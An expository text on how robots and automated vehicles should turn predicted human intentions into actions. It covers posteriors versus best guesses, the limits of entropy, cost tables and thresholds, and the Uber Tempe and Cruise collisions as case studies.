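Using the mean to avoid these problems with the mode can predict a position where the person will never be. Suppose a person will walk past a pillar either 1 m to the left of its centre, with probability 0.55, or 1 m to the right, with probability 0.45. The mean is 0.1 m left of centre, where the person will not walk. It still minimises expected squared loss, which is 0.99, compared with 1.80 for the mode, 1 m to the left.

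Whether the mean is useful depends on the task. A robot that must hand the person a part, and can reach half a metre, would miss every time if it went to the mean, but would succeed 55% of the time if it went left. If it instead had to stay at least 0.8 m from the person's path, the mean, 0.1 m left of centre, would be safe whichever way the person went, provided the pillar wasn't in the way.

Zhang (2026), in *ZipDrift*, measured the damage averaging can do in a simulated race. A car comes up behind a slower one and can pass it on either side. Its planner looks only 0.15 seconds ahead, which is too short to prepare for overtaking, so a neural network adds a correction to the planner's cost function that moves the car to one side early. In 53% of the 800 situations, there were safe corrections on both sides, separated by corrections that led to a crash.

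One network was trained to minimise squared error on corrections weighted by how well they had worked. This pulls its output towards the average of the good corrections. In one symmetric situation that Zhang plots, that average falls inside the range that leads to a crash. Over 200 test situations, the network crashed in 43% of those with safe corrections on both sides and in none of the others, or 21% overall. The planner without any correction did worse, crashing in 28.5%.

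Averaging did little harm when the training examples were consistent. A network crashed in 0.8% of the tests when it imitated a long-sighted expert that always took the better side. The better side changed with the situation, and the network could learn when to switch. When Zhang had the expert choose at random between nearly equal options, the imitating network's crash rate rose to 16.5%.

Zhang's method, ZipDrift, generates eight candidate corrections, estimates the cost of each and uses the one with the lowest. It crashed in 0.2% of the tests. A simpler method that did the same with 201 evenly spaced corrections performed equally well. Both methods compare corrections by estimated cost instead of averaging the good ones. The tests used a deliberately simple simulation with one opponent on a straight track, and the planner knew where the opponent was going. The two peaks were therefore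 two good actions for the car, not two possible intentions of the other driver.

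## Why the same best guess can call for different actions

On three reaches at the workbench, the arm's probabilities of a crossing are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.45. "Clear" is the most probable intention each time. The table gives the expected cost of each action in seconds, with the lowest in bold.

| Probability of crossing | Best guess | Proceed | Slow down | Stop | Excess cost of proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
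| 0.01 | Clear | **1** | 3.17 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.10 | Clear | 10 | **4.7** | 8 | 5.3 |
| 0.45 | Clear | 45 | 10.65 | **8** | 37 |

The arm should proceed on the first reach, slow down on the second and stop on the third. An arm that acts on the best guess proceeds all three times, and on the third reach it loses an average of 37 seconds more than it would by stopping.

No other fixed response to "clear" is right on all three reaches either. If the three posteriors are equally common, people cross in 18.7% of the reaches labelled "clear". That figure lies between the two thresholds, so a planner that receives only the label should slow down. The label is still evidence about how probable a crossing is, but it is a mistake to treat it as a fact about the person.

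### Confidence and entropy

If the predictor also reports its confidence, meaning the probability of its best guess, that solves the problem on this bench. There are only two intentions, so "clear, 55%" implies a 45% probability of crossing, and the planner has the full posterior. With three intentions, the confidence would give the planner only the combined probability of the other two.

Some designs use the entropy of the posterior instead, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

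H = −Σ P(i | x) log P(i | x).

An intention with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is zero when one intention has all the probability and highest when all are equally probable. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

Now let the person also reach for a far shelf, well away from the arm. This is as harmless as staying clear, so the three actions again cost 0, 3 and 8. Two posteriors can then look identical in summary:

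| | Posterior A | Posterior B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Far shelf | 0.4 | 0 |
| Crosses | 0 | 0.4 |
| Best guess and confidence | Clear, 60% | Clear, 60% |
| Entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Expected cost of proceeding | **0** | 40 |
| Expected cost of slowing down | 3 | 9.8 |
| Expected cost of stopping | 8 | **8** |

The arm should proceed under A and stop under B. Entropy can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which intention has which probability. The same is true of the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.2 in both cases.

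No entropy threshold can fix this. If "clear" and "far shelf" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit and the arm should proceed. If "clear" has a probability of 0.9 and "crosses" has 0.1, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, but the arm should slow down. A rule that makes the arm more cautious as entropy rises would wrongly make it more cautious in the first case than in the second.

Both summaries are correct measures of uncertainty for some other decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) starts from a decision and its loss function, and measures uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available action. Under the 0-1 loss, this is one minus the probability of the best guess, so the confidence score measures uncertainty for someone whose only task is to name the intention. Entropy corresponds to the logarithmic loss, where the task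 is to state a probability for every intention and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Stating one's actual probabilities minimizes the expected loss, which then equals the entropy. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* names data coding and a form of gambling as problems where this loss is clearly appropriate.

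The arm has to choose an action, so its measure of uncertainty is the expected cost of its Bayes action, which is 0 under A and 8 under B. This number reflects how much harm the uncertainty does, but it doesn't always identify which action to take. A robot that is 90% sure the worker wants the wrench can have the same expected cost as one that is 90% sure the worker wants the hammer, even though they should fetch different tools.

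### Shared control weighted by entropy

Entropy nevertheless sets how much control some robots take from their operators. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, describe a robot arm that a person steers with a game controller to pick items out of a container. From the joystick movements and the person's gaze, the robot computes a posterior over six possible targets. It divides the entropy by the maximum for six targets, log 6, to get a number Ĥ between 0 and 1. At each step of a short look-ahead, it then keeps the following cost low, up to a constant factor:

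Ĥ |p − h|² + (1 − Ĥ) Σ b(g) |p − g|².

Here p is the gripper's position, h is the position the operator has commanded, and b(g) is the probability that the operator wants the object at position g. When all six objects are equally probable, Ĥ is 1 and the operator has full control. When one object has probability 1, Ĥ is 0 and the arm moves to that object on its own.

Since the costs are squared distances, the best position is the weighted average Ĥh + (1 − Ĥ)m, as long as no limit on speed or position prevents it. Here m is the mean position of the objects under the posterior. The full posterior determines the robot's target, m, but entropy alone determines the robot's share of the control, 1 − Ĥ.

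The comparison of A and B also applies to this design. If two of the objects have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Ĥ is 0.38 and the robot's share is 0.62, whichever two objects they are. If they lie 5 cm apart, m is within 3 cm of both, so moving towards m helps the operator whichever one they want. If they lie 40 cm apart, m is 16 cm from one and 24 cm from the other, and the robot pulls just as hard towards a spot with nothing to pick up. Its share would also stay the same if one of the objects were fragile.

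These faults would matter more on the bench than they do in the container, where every possible intention is to pick something up and a wrong start usually wastes only a few seconds. To prevent collisions, Genua and colleagues also require the controller to keep a minimum distance from obstacles, whatever the entropy.

In return, the designer gets a simple rule and doesn't have to set a cost for each pair of action and intention. Control also passes gradually between person and robot, whereas earlier designs often switched between manual and automatic control at a confidence threshold, which can disorient the operator. But the mean position m also moves smoothly as the posterior changes, and so does the best action for many other costs that vary continuously, so smoothness doesn't depend on entropy.

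Genua and colleagues tested the design with 20 people. Picking up an item with it took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two earlier methods. The faster earlier method was given the target in advance but only helped once the gripper was close to it, and participants rated it about as highly as the new design. The slower one weighted the targets by distance, which worked badly when objects were close together. Neither comparison isolates the effect of entropy, because the new design also tracked gaze and started helping earlier. Genua and colleagues plan to study methods that adjust autonomy using the belief itself instead of its entropy.

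*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) uses two confidence scores. One model infers what the person wants and outputs a single instruction with a confidence score. A second model turns the instruction into movements and outputs its confidence in carrying them out. This second score covers the risk that the robot will perform a task badly even when the instruction is correct. Neither score distinguishes a harmless alternative intention from a dangerous one.

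*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that the best level of assistance falls as entropy rises. The proof sketch assumes that extra help always becomes more valuable as the belief becomes more concentrated, which isn't true of every task. The paper mentions a user who may want a large water glass or a small pill bottle, and the bottle takes more precision to grasp. Suppose the ideal share of assistance is 0.3 for the glass and 0.8 for the bottle, and the cost grows as the square of the distance from the ideal. At even odds, the best share is 0.55. If the robot then learns that the user wants the glass, entropy falls to zero, but the best share also falls, to 0.3.

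Farhadi and colleagues built a controller that takes the whole posterior as input. When goals were highly uncertain, it improved completion time by 23% over designs that infer a goal first and then decide how much to help. They also trained the inference and the control together, so using the whole posterior may not account for all of the gain.

### What the predictor should pass to the planner

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that an agent can choose the action with the best average result using only the posterior probabilities it computes from an observation. The camera image, the speed of the hand and the time of day affect the choice only through those probabilities.

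For a single choice, the planner needs only the expected cost of each action. On the bench that means three numbers, even if the predictor distinguishes a thousand possible hand paths. But to calculate them, the predictor needs the arm's cost table, and it has to repeat the calculation whenever the table changes, for example when the arm swaps a foam block for a blade. Planners with different costs can all use the same posterior.

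The system also has to keep the full posterior from one moment to the next, because it can't update expected costs on a new observation from those costs alone. For example, the posteriors (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) over "clear", "far shelf" and "crosses" both give expected costs of 10, 4.7 and 8, so the arm should slow down in either case. The hand then stretches further out, a motion with probability 0.2 if the person means to stay clear and 0.8 under either of the other intentions. Bayes' rule raises the probability of crossing to 0.16 in the first case, where the arm should keep moving slowly, and to 0.31 in the second, where it should stop.

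The answer changes if the robot has a different aim. Simeone also considers a risk-averse agent that picks a risk level, such as 5%, and aims for the best result it can guarantee with 95% probability. It can achieve this by using a suitably chosen prediction set, a list of possibilities that contains the truth with at least 95% probability, and choosing the action with the best worst case on that list. At a 1% probability of crossing, the list can contain only "clear", and the arm proceeds. At 10% or 45%, the list must include both intentions, and the arm stops. The arm never chooses to slow down. At a 20% risk level, it would proceed even at a 10% probability of crossing, however severe a collision would be, because this aim ignores the severity of outcomes outside the guarantee.

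*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) proposes a formal "interface contract" between the parts of a humanoid robot. Under this contract, the intent module continuously sends the planner probabilities over a person's goals, movements and forces, rather than a single estimate.

Software for self-driving cars, by contrast, has often discarded uncertainty at an earlier stage, between recognising an object and predicting its path. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that most forecasting methods take only the most likely values from the perception system, and that their predictions are often overconfident as a result. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examines labels such as "car" or "pedestrian". In a large set of driving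 data from Lyft, the most likely label changed during observation for 2.1% of all road users and objects. In one case, the software mistook a nearby car in the middle of an intersection for a pedestrian.

Smoothing the labels with a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of the changes, because most wrong labels lasted longer than that. The team instead gave the forecasting model the probabilities of all the labels, which improved its predictions when the labels were uncertain and didn't reduce its overall accuracy. This only works if the perception system's probabilities reflect how uncertain the label is, but Lyft's system put nearly all the probability on one label even while that label was changing.

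### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that point. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, describes how the software handled what the car's sensors detected.

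The software labelled each object, then predicted its path from a goal typical of that label and from the object's earlier positions (its tracking history). It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an unknown object, labelled "other", no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

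The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the car was travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
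| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

She was walking across the road the whole time. The software kept treating her as stationary because it lost her tracking history. At 2.6 seconds, for example, it relabeled her as a "bicycle" and had no past positions for the new label. A tenth of a second later, it had a little history again and predicted that the bicycle would ride along its lane.

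At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms and to give the human operator time to take over. After that second, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph.

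#### The NTSB's findings

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also names failures at Uber as contributing causes. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing risks, supervised its operators poorly and did too little to prevent them from becoming complacent about the automation. The NTSB traces all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It lists two further factors: the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

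The NTSB treats the software's errors as part of risk management. It expects a system under development to make mistakes, and faults Uber for not adequately protecting people against them. For instance, Uber switched off the car's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, the car's maker, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The built-in braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

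#### A decision-theoretic reading

The mechanism the NTSB describes resembles predict-then-act, though the NTSB doesn't analyse the crash in terms of posteriors and expected costs. The software chose a single label and used it to determine the goal. For more than a second, the label switched back and forth, and the prediction changed with it. A system that kept probabilities for all the labels could have slowed down early because of this uncertainty. Slowing down unnecessarily loses a few seconds, but failing to slow down can kill someone, so even a very low probability of danger is enough to justify slowing down.

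Discarding the tracking history was a separate error. A person's past positions are evidence of where they are going, whether the software classifies them as a cyclist or an unknown object. The same error at the bench would be returning to the prior every time the camera software switched between detecting a glove on the person's hand and not detecting one.

However, keeping all the labels would not have been enough by itself. The software's set of possible goals did not include crossing the road away from a crosswalk, even for pedestrians, and a posterior can't give weight to a possibility missing from the model. The software could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label.

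The braking rule also resembles a 0-1 loss. By braking hard only when that would prevent a collision, the software treated all collisions as equally bad, although a slower impact does less harm. An expected-cost calculation would have counted the lower impact speed as a benefit.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when braking can only reduce the force of an impact. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran a newer version with these changes on the sensor data from the crash. In that simulation, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The newer version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed.

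## Setting the costs

The thresholds in the bench example come from its cost table, whose numbers have so far been illustrative. To set real costs, a designer can list the possible outcomes of each action, express their costs in one unit, ask who bears each cost, and then check the resulting thresholds.

### From outcomes to numbers

Costs should be assigned to outcomes, such as a bruised hand or a late delivery, rather than to labels such as "wrong prediction", because a wrong prediction has no cost if the robot arm was going to stop anyway.

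Designers often put a cost on behaviour that usually leads to bad outcomes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on cars that learn to drive from a reward, and judged that at least 13 of them rewarded or penalised behaviour in this way. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian acting unpredictably.

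*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the opposite criticism, that penalizing only collisions gives a near miss the same score as a safe drive. This matters if the near miss frightened the worker, because the fright is an outcome and belongs on the list. If the near miss only showed that a collision had been likely, the expected cost already includes that risk through the probability of a collision.

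Any outcome left off the list is given a cost of zero. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that is rewarded for progress but not for its passengers' comfort, and so learns to accelerate harshly. At the bench, a designer could easily forget that needless stops annoy people. If each one annoys the worker as much as four lost seconds, stopping costs 12 when the person stays clear and still 8 when the person crosses, so the threshold for stopping rises from 29% to 43%. At a crossing probability of 35%, the arm should now slow down instead of stopping.

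Seconds are a convenient unit of cost at a bench, but a car's designer also has to weigh fuel, fines and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, because governments already put prices on some outcomes that seem to have no price. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a "statistical life" at $11.6 million in 2020. This figure applies to small changes in risk, not to the life of a particular person, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. If lost time costs one cent a second ($36 an hour), an eight-second stop costs 8 cents and is worth making if it removes a risk of death greater than about 7 in a billion.

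Costs in a common unit aren't always proportional to something easy to measure, such as distance or time. Knox and colleagues would much rather use a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start than one that always stops halfway, though both make the same average progress. The cost therefore has to depend on where the passenger ends up, not on the distance covered. Similarly, one 60-second delay at the bench may be worse than 20 three-second delays if the longer delay halts the rest of the production line.

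The people who bear the costs often don't set them. At the bench, the factory loses the time and the worker gets hurt. On a road, the costs also fall on people in other cars, cyclists and residents, none of whom chose the car's software. A company that enters only the costs it will bear itself can get a very different table, and the arm may act differently as a result.

### Reading costs back from a threshold

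People often find it easier to say when a robot should act than to assign a cost to an injury. A designer can start with their answer and solve the threshold formula for the costs that answer implies.

Suppose a robot acts only when it is more than 90% confident that an action is right, and otherwise does nothing. Let missing a useful action cost 1 and taking a wrong action cost W. At a confidence of p, doing nothing has an expected cost of p, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. The two are equal at the 90% threshold, so 0.9 = 0.1W and W = 9. The robot's designer is therefore treating a wrong action as nine times as costly as a missed useful one, perhaps without having thought about it.

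For a threshold t, the ratio is t/(1 − t). It is 1 at 50%, 3 at 75%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so raising a threshold from 90% to 99% multiplies the implied cost of a mistake by eleven. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same conversion to set penalties for wrong answers in tests where a language model may reply "I don't know". The preprint misprints the penalty at 75% as 2, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3.

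Using one threshold for every task implies the same cost ratio for all of them. If a household robot needs 90% confidence both to bring a cup and to hand over a knife, the threshold implies that a mistake in either task is nine times as bad as a missed chance to help. That ratio may be reasonable for the cup but is probably wrong for the knife.

The implied ratio also holds only if the robot's confidence is accurate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule of this kind rewards answering above the threshold but doesn't ensure that a model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. If a robot is right only 80% of the time when it reports 90%, it acts as though the ratio were 4.

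With several thresholds, a designer can work out most of a cost table without asking anyone to state every cost. Suppose the workers at the bench agree on the delays, and say that the arm should slow down at a crossing probability of 3/83 and stop at 5/17. At the stopping threshold, the odds of a crossing are 5/12. Stopping wastes five seconds more than slowing down if the person stays clear, so it must save 5 ÷ (5/12) = 12 seconds if the person crosses. Since stopping costs 8 seconds, a crossing at slow speed must cost 20. Slowing down wastes three seconds more than proceeding if the person stays clear, so by the same reasoning it must save 3 ÷ (3/80) = 80 seconds if the person crosses. A crossing at full speed must therefore cost 100 seconds.

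#### The risks that published rewards accept

Knox and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to test rewards for self-driving cars. They compared three outcomes: the car stays parked, reaches its destination, or crashes halfway there. They calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. They could make the comparison for nine of the rewards they studied closely, and seven of those gave a higher score to driving halfway and crashing than to staying parked.

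The other two had the right order but still allowed far too much risk. The strictest of the nine would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old US drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

Newer rewards can fail the same test. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, so a trip with one collision scores 0.25, while never setting off scores 0. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Ignoring the smaller rewards for speed and progress, and any separate safety mechanism, a trip is worth making as long as the chance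 of hitting someone is below 25/40, or 62.5%.

The costs used in training usually reflect what makes training work, not how bad an injury would be. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm loses 0.05 for every time step and a further 0.2 for every step it spends inside a pillar. The added penalty for one step of collision equals the penalty for four steps of delay. The arm can pass through the pillars because, in early runs that ended at the first collision, a version without the paper's extra safety term learned to collide every time.

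Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a heavy collision penalty can teach a car to stay parked early in training. They suggest fixing the true cost first, then giving collisions a lower weight early in training and raising it to the true value as the car improves. A designer who reuses a reward from a training experiment in a working robot also accepts the risks that the reward allows.

### How precise the cost of a collision has to be

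The cost of hitting a hand is the least certain number in the bench table. Call it C, and let a crossing at slow speed cost C/5, as it does in the table. At a crossing probability of 0.10, the expected costs are:

- Proceed: 0.10C
- Slow down: 0.90 × 3 + 0.10 × C/5 = 2.7 + 0.02C
- Stop: 8

Proceeding and slowing down have the same expected cost when 0.08C = 2.7, so C = 33.75. Slowing down and stopping have the same expected cost when 0.02C = 5.3, so C = 265. The arm should proceed if C is below 33.75, slow down if C is between 33.75 and 265, and stop if C is above 265. Two people who set C at 50 and 250 should both choose slowing down, even though their values differ by a factor of five.

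The range depends on the probability of a crossing:

| Probability of crossing | Proceed if C is below | Stop if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 371 | 2,515 |
| 0.10 | 33.75 | 265 |
| 0.45 | 4.6 | 71 |

A rough value is therefore often enough for a particular reach, but a designer has to check it at the probabilities the arm will encounter. The designer can use the same method to test the assumption that a slow crossing costs a fifth as much as a fast one. With C at 100 and a crossing probability of 0.10, slowing down remains the best action until a slow crossing costs 53% as much as a fast one.

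Mistakes near the edge of a range add little excess cost, while large ones can add a lot. If the designer enters 100 and the true cost is 300, the arm slows down when it should stop, at an excess cost of 0.7 seconds. If the true cost is 1,000, the excess cost is 14.7 seconds. Underestimating the cost of a severe injury can therefore add much more excess cost here than overestimating the cost of a mild one, since an arm that stops needlessly loses at most eight seconds.

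Under the same test, the arm's choice can depend on whose costs the table includes. Suppose the factory would bear 30 of the 100 seconds for a collision and the worker would bear the other 70. If the factory counted only its own share, it would set C at 30, and the arm would proceed.

### Harms that people refuse to trade against time

Many people would refuse to say how many seconds of work a crushed hand is worth. If a collision counts as 100 seconds of lost work, saving three seconds on each of 34 reaches outweighs one collision. Some people reject that trade however many seconds a collision counts for, because enough small time savings would still outweigh an injury.

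A hard constraint avoids weighing injury against delay by ruling out any action that could injure someone. Taken literally, it would keep the arm from moving whenever anyone was near the bench, because the noisily rational model gives every possible movement some probability, including a crossing, and even a slow arm can hit a hand. A usable constraint therefore has to allow actions whose probability of injury is below some limit.

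A probability limit allows an action only if its chance of injury is low enough, and the arm then takes the quickest action allowed. For the arm on the bench, suppose that the cost of 20 for a slow crossing represents a one-in-five chance of a collision, with each collision counted as 100 seconds. The hand can make three motions, after which slowing down leads to a collision with probability 2%, 10% and 5% respectively. A limit of 2% per reach therefore lets the arm slow down after the first of these motions and makes it stop after the other two.

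This rule treats a risk of 0.1% the same as one of 1.9%, but accepts any delay to reduce a risk from 2.1% to 1.9%. It also ignores how severe the injury would be, unless the designer sets separate limits for bruises and broken bones. Over 1,000 reaches, it permits up to 20 collisions, or more if the software reapplies the limit several times during each reach. When no action meets the limit, for example because a hand is already under the moving arm, the designer needs another rule.

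Limiting the overall collision rate solves some of these problems, but it reintroduces a cost per collision. Suppose the factory accepts collisions in at most 2% of all reaches. The earlier Bayes policy, which slows down after the first and third motions and stops after the second, has exactly that collision rate and delays each reach by an average of 4.2 seconds. No policy within the limit has a shorter average delay. The Bayes policy minimizes the total cost of delays and collisions at 100 seconds per collision, and a policy with less delay and no more collisions would have a lower total.

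The same policy has the lowest total for any collision penalty between 65 and 115 seconds. A manager who accepts the 2% limit has therefore implicitly set a penalty in that range, even if they refuse to name one. A real factory would want a far stricter limit, which would imply a far higher penalty.

A limit on the overall injury rate has a practical advantage over a weight on injury relative to delay, because workers and regulators can compare the limit with injury records, but nobody can observe the weight. A designer can use both by agreeing on an acceptable injury rate with the people at risk, finding the weight that achieves it with the least delay, and using that weight to choose the action on each reach.

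### What a cap does to rare, severe outcomes

The cost of 100 seconds for a collision may be an average over very different injuries. Suppose 999 collisions in 1,000 cause a bruise, which costs 60 seconds, and the other crushes the hand, which costs 40,000 seconds. The average is about 100 seconds, and the rare injury contributes 40 of them.

Suppose the designer caps every cost at 1,000 seconds, ten times the average cost of a collision. The cap changes only the cost of an injury, which follows one collision in a thousand, but it lowers the average to 61 seconds because injuries now add only one second to it. If a slow crossing still costs 20 seconds, the threshold for slowing down rises from a crossing probability of 3.6% to 6.8%. At a probability of 5%, the arm now proceeds at full speed instead of slowing down.

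Capping the cost also removes any reason to make a severe outcome less severe. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores each 3.2-second stretch of driving −5 if the car collides with anything or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre. A scrape therefore scores the same as a full-speed crash, so braking has no value once a collision is certain. The braking rule in Uber's test car had the same flaw.

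Some designers make the penalty depend on speed instead. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, multiply the collision penalty by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty for a collision at 20 m/s is 1.5 times the penalty at 10 m/s. The car's kinetic energy is four times as high, so the penalty may still grow too slowly with speed, but braking always reduces the penalty.

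Caps do guard against carelessly large numbers. If a designer enters a billion seconds as the cost of an imagined disaster, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of it adds 10 seconds to an action's expected cost, enough to make the arm stop. Checking the estimates of the disaster's cost and probability is a better remedy, because a cap would also reduce the cost assigned to real disasters. Designers who want rare disasters to count for more than they add to the expected cost need a different decision rule, such as one that focuses on the worst cases.

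### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software could either pull the car over out of traffic or keep it where it was, depending on factors such as who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact.

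The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for the company, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the firm's analysis. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors picked up only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car. It responded by having the car pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

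The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before it moved again, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped for good only after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others and treated this as a fault. Exponent also found that the car was already in the outermost lane, but that a map error kept the software from recognising this.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and updated the part that detects collisions. According to the company, a car with the update would have stayed where it was on 2 October. The recall filing doesn't specify whether the new version locates impacts more accurately or requires more certainty before pulling over. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before those cars returned to the road. The company had ceased operations by the time NHTSA,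 the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

#### Staying put or pulling over

The two responses have very different costs, depending on where the person is:

| Action | Person is clear of the car | Person is under or in front of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | Blocked lane, delay, some risk of another crash | No further injury from the car's movement |
| Pull over | Little or none | Dragging, with severe or fatal injury |

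When a robotaxi stays put, other road users bear the cost, and they complain to the city and the company. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reports that a software bug once made about a dozen Cruise cars stop in one intersection and block traffic for hours. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, raises the possibility that criticism of stranded cars encouraged Cruise to move them quickly after a collision.

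Dragging someone does far more harm than blocking a lane, but it happens much less often. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. A designer who set costs by how often each problem occurs would therefore give too much weight to blocked lanes.

Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane needlessly. The threshold formula then gives 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should stay put whenever the probability that someone is under or in front of it exceeds that threshold, even if a side impact is by far the most probable explanation.

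The analysis here is a reconstruction, because the public record gives no posterior for where the woman was and doesn't show what costs, if any, Cruise assigned to the two responses. The published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted (Stanford CIS, 2024).

Public information suggests that Cruise handled uncertainty about what its car had hit cautiously. After a collision, the software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person, so it didn't matter that it had stopped recognising the woman as a pedestrian. It also ranked collisions by how likely they were to injure someone. But it misjudged where the impact had occurred and seems to have relied on that single answer.

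Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for a remote operator. One connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again by then. Waiting that long would have done little harm if the road was clear, and would have avoided the dragging if the operator had told the car to stay put. He also points out that what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which the car was trying to reach, requires only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk.

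Setting better costs might not have been enough to keep the car still. If the faulty tracking had led the software to put the probability that a person was in front of the car at one in a million, pulling over would have had the lower expected cost even if dragging someone were set at 1,000 times the cost of blocking a lane.

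## When the probabilities are wrong

Well-chosen costs don't help much if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the predictor on the bench gives a crossing probability of 0.02 after a motion that leads to a crossing 10% of the time. The error doesn't change its best guess, which is "clear" at either probability and is right in 90% of these reaches. But at 0.02 the arm calculates an expected cost of 2 seconds for proceeding and 3.34 for slowing down, so it proceeds. The true expected costs are 10 seconds for proceeding and 4.7 for slowing down.

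Accuracy over many reaches doesn't reveal the error either. Suppose a predictor divides every crossing probability by five, giving 2%, 10% and 5% after the bench's three motions instead of 10%, 50% and 25%. It always guesses "clear" and is right in 75% of all reaches, the same as the best guess under the correct probabilities. But the arm now proceeds after the first motion and slows down after the other two, at an average cost of 9.9 seconds instead of 6.2. The arm would do better to ignore the predictor and always slow down, at an average cost of 7.25 seconds.

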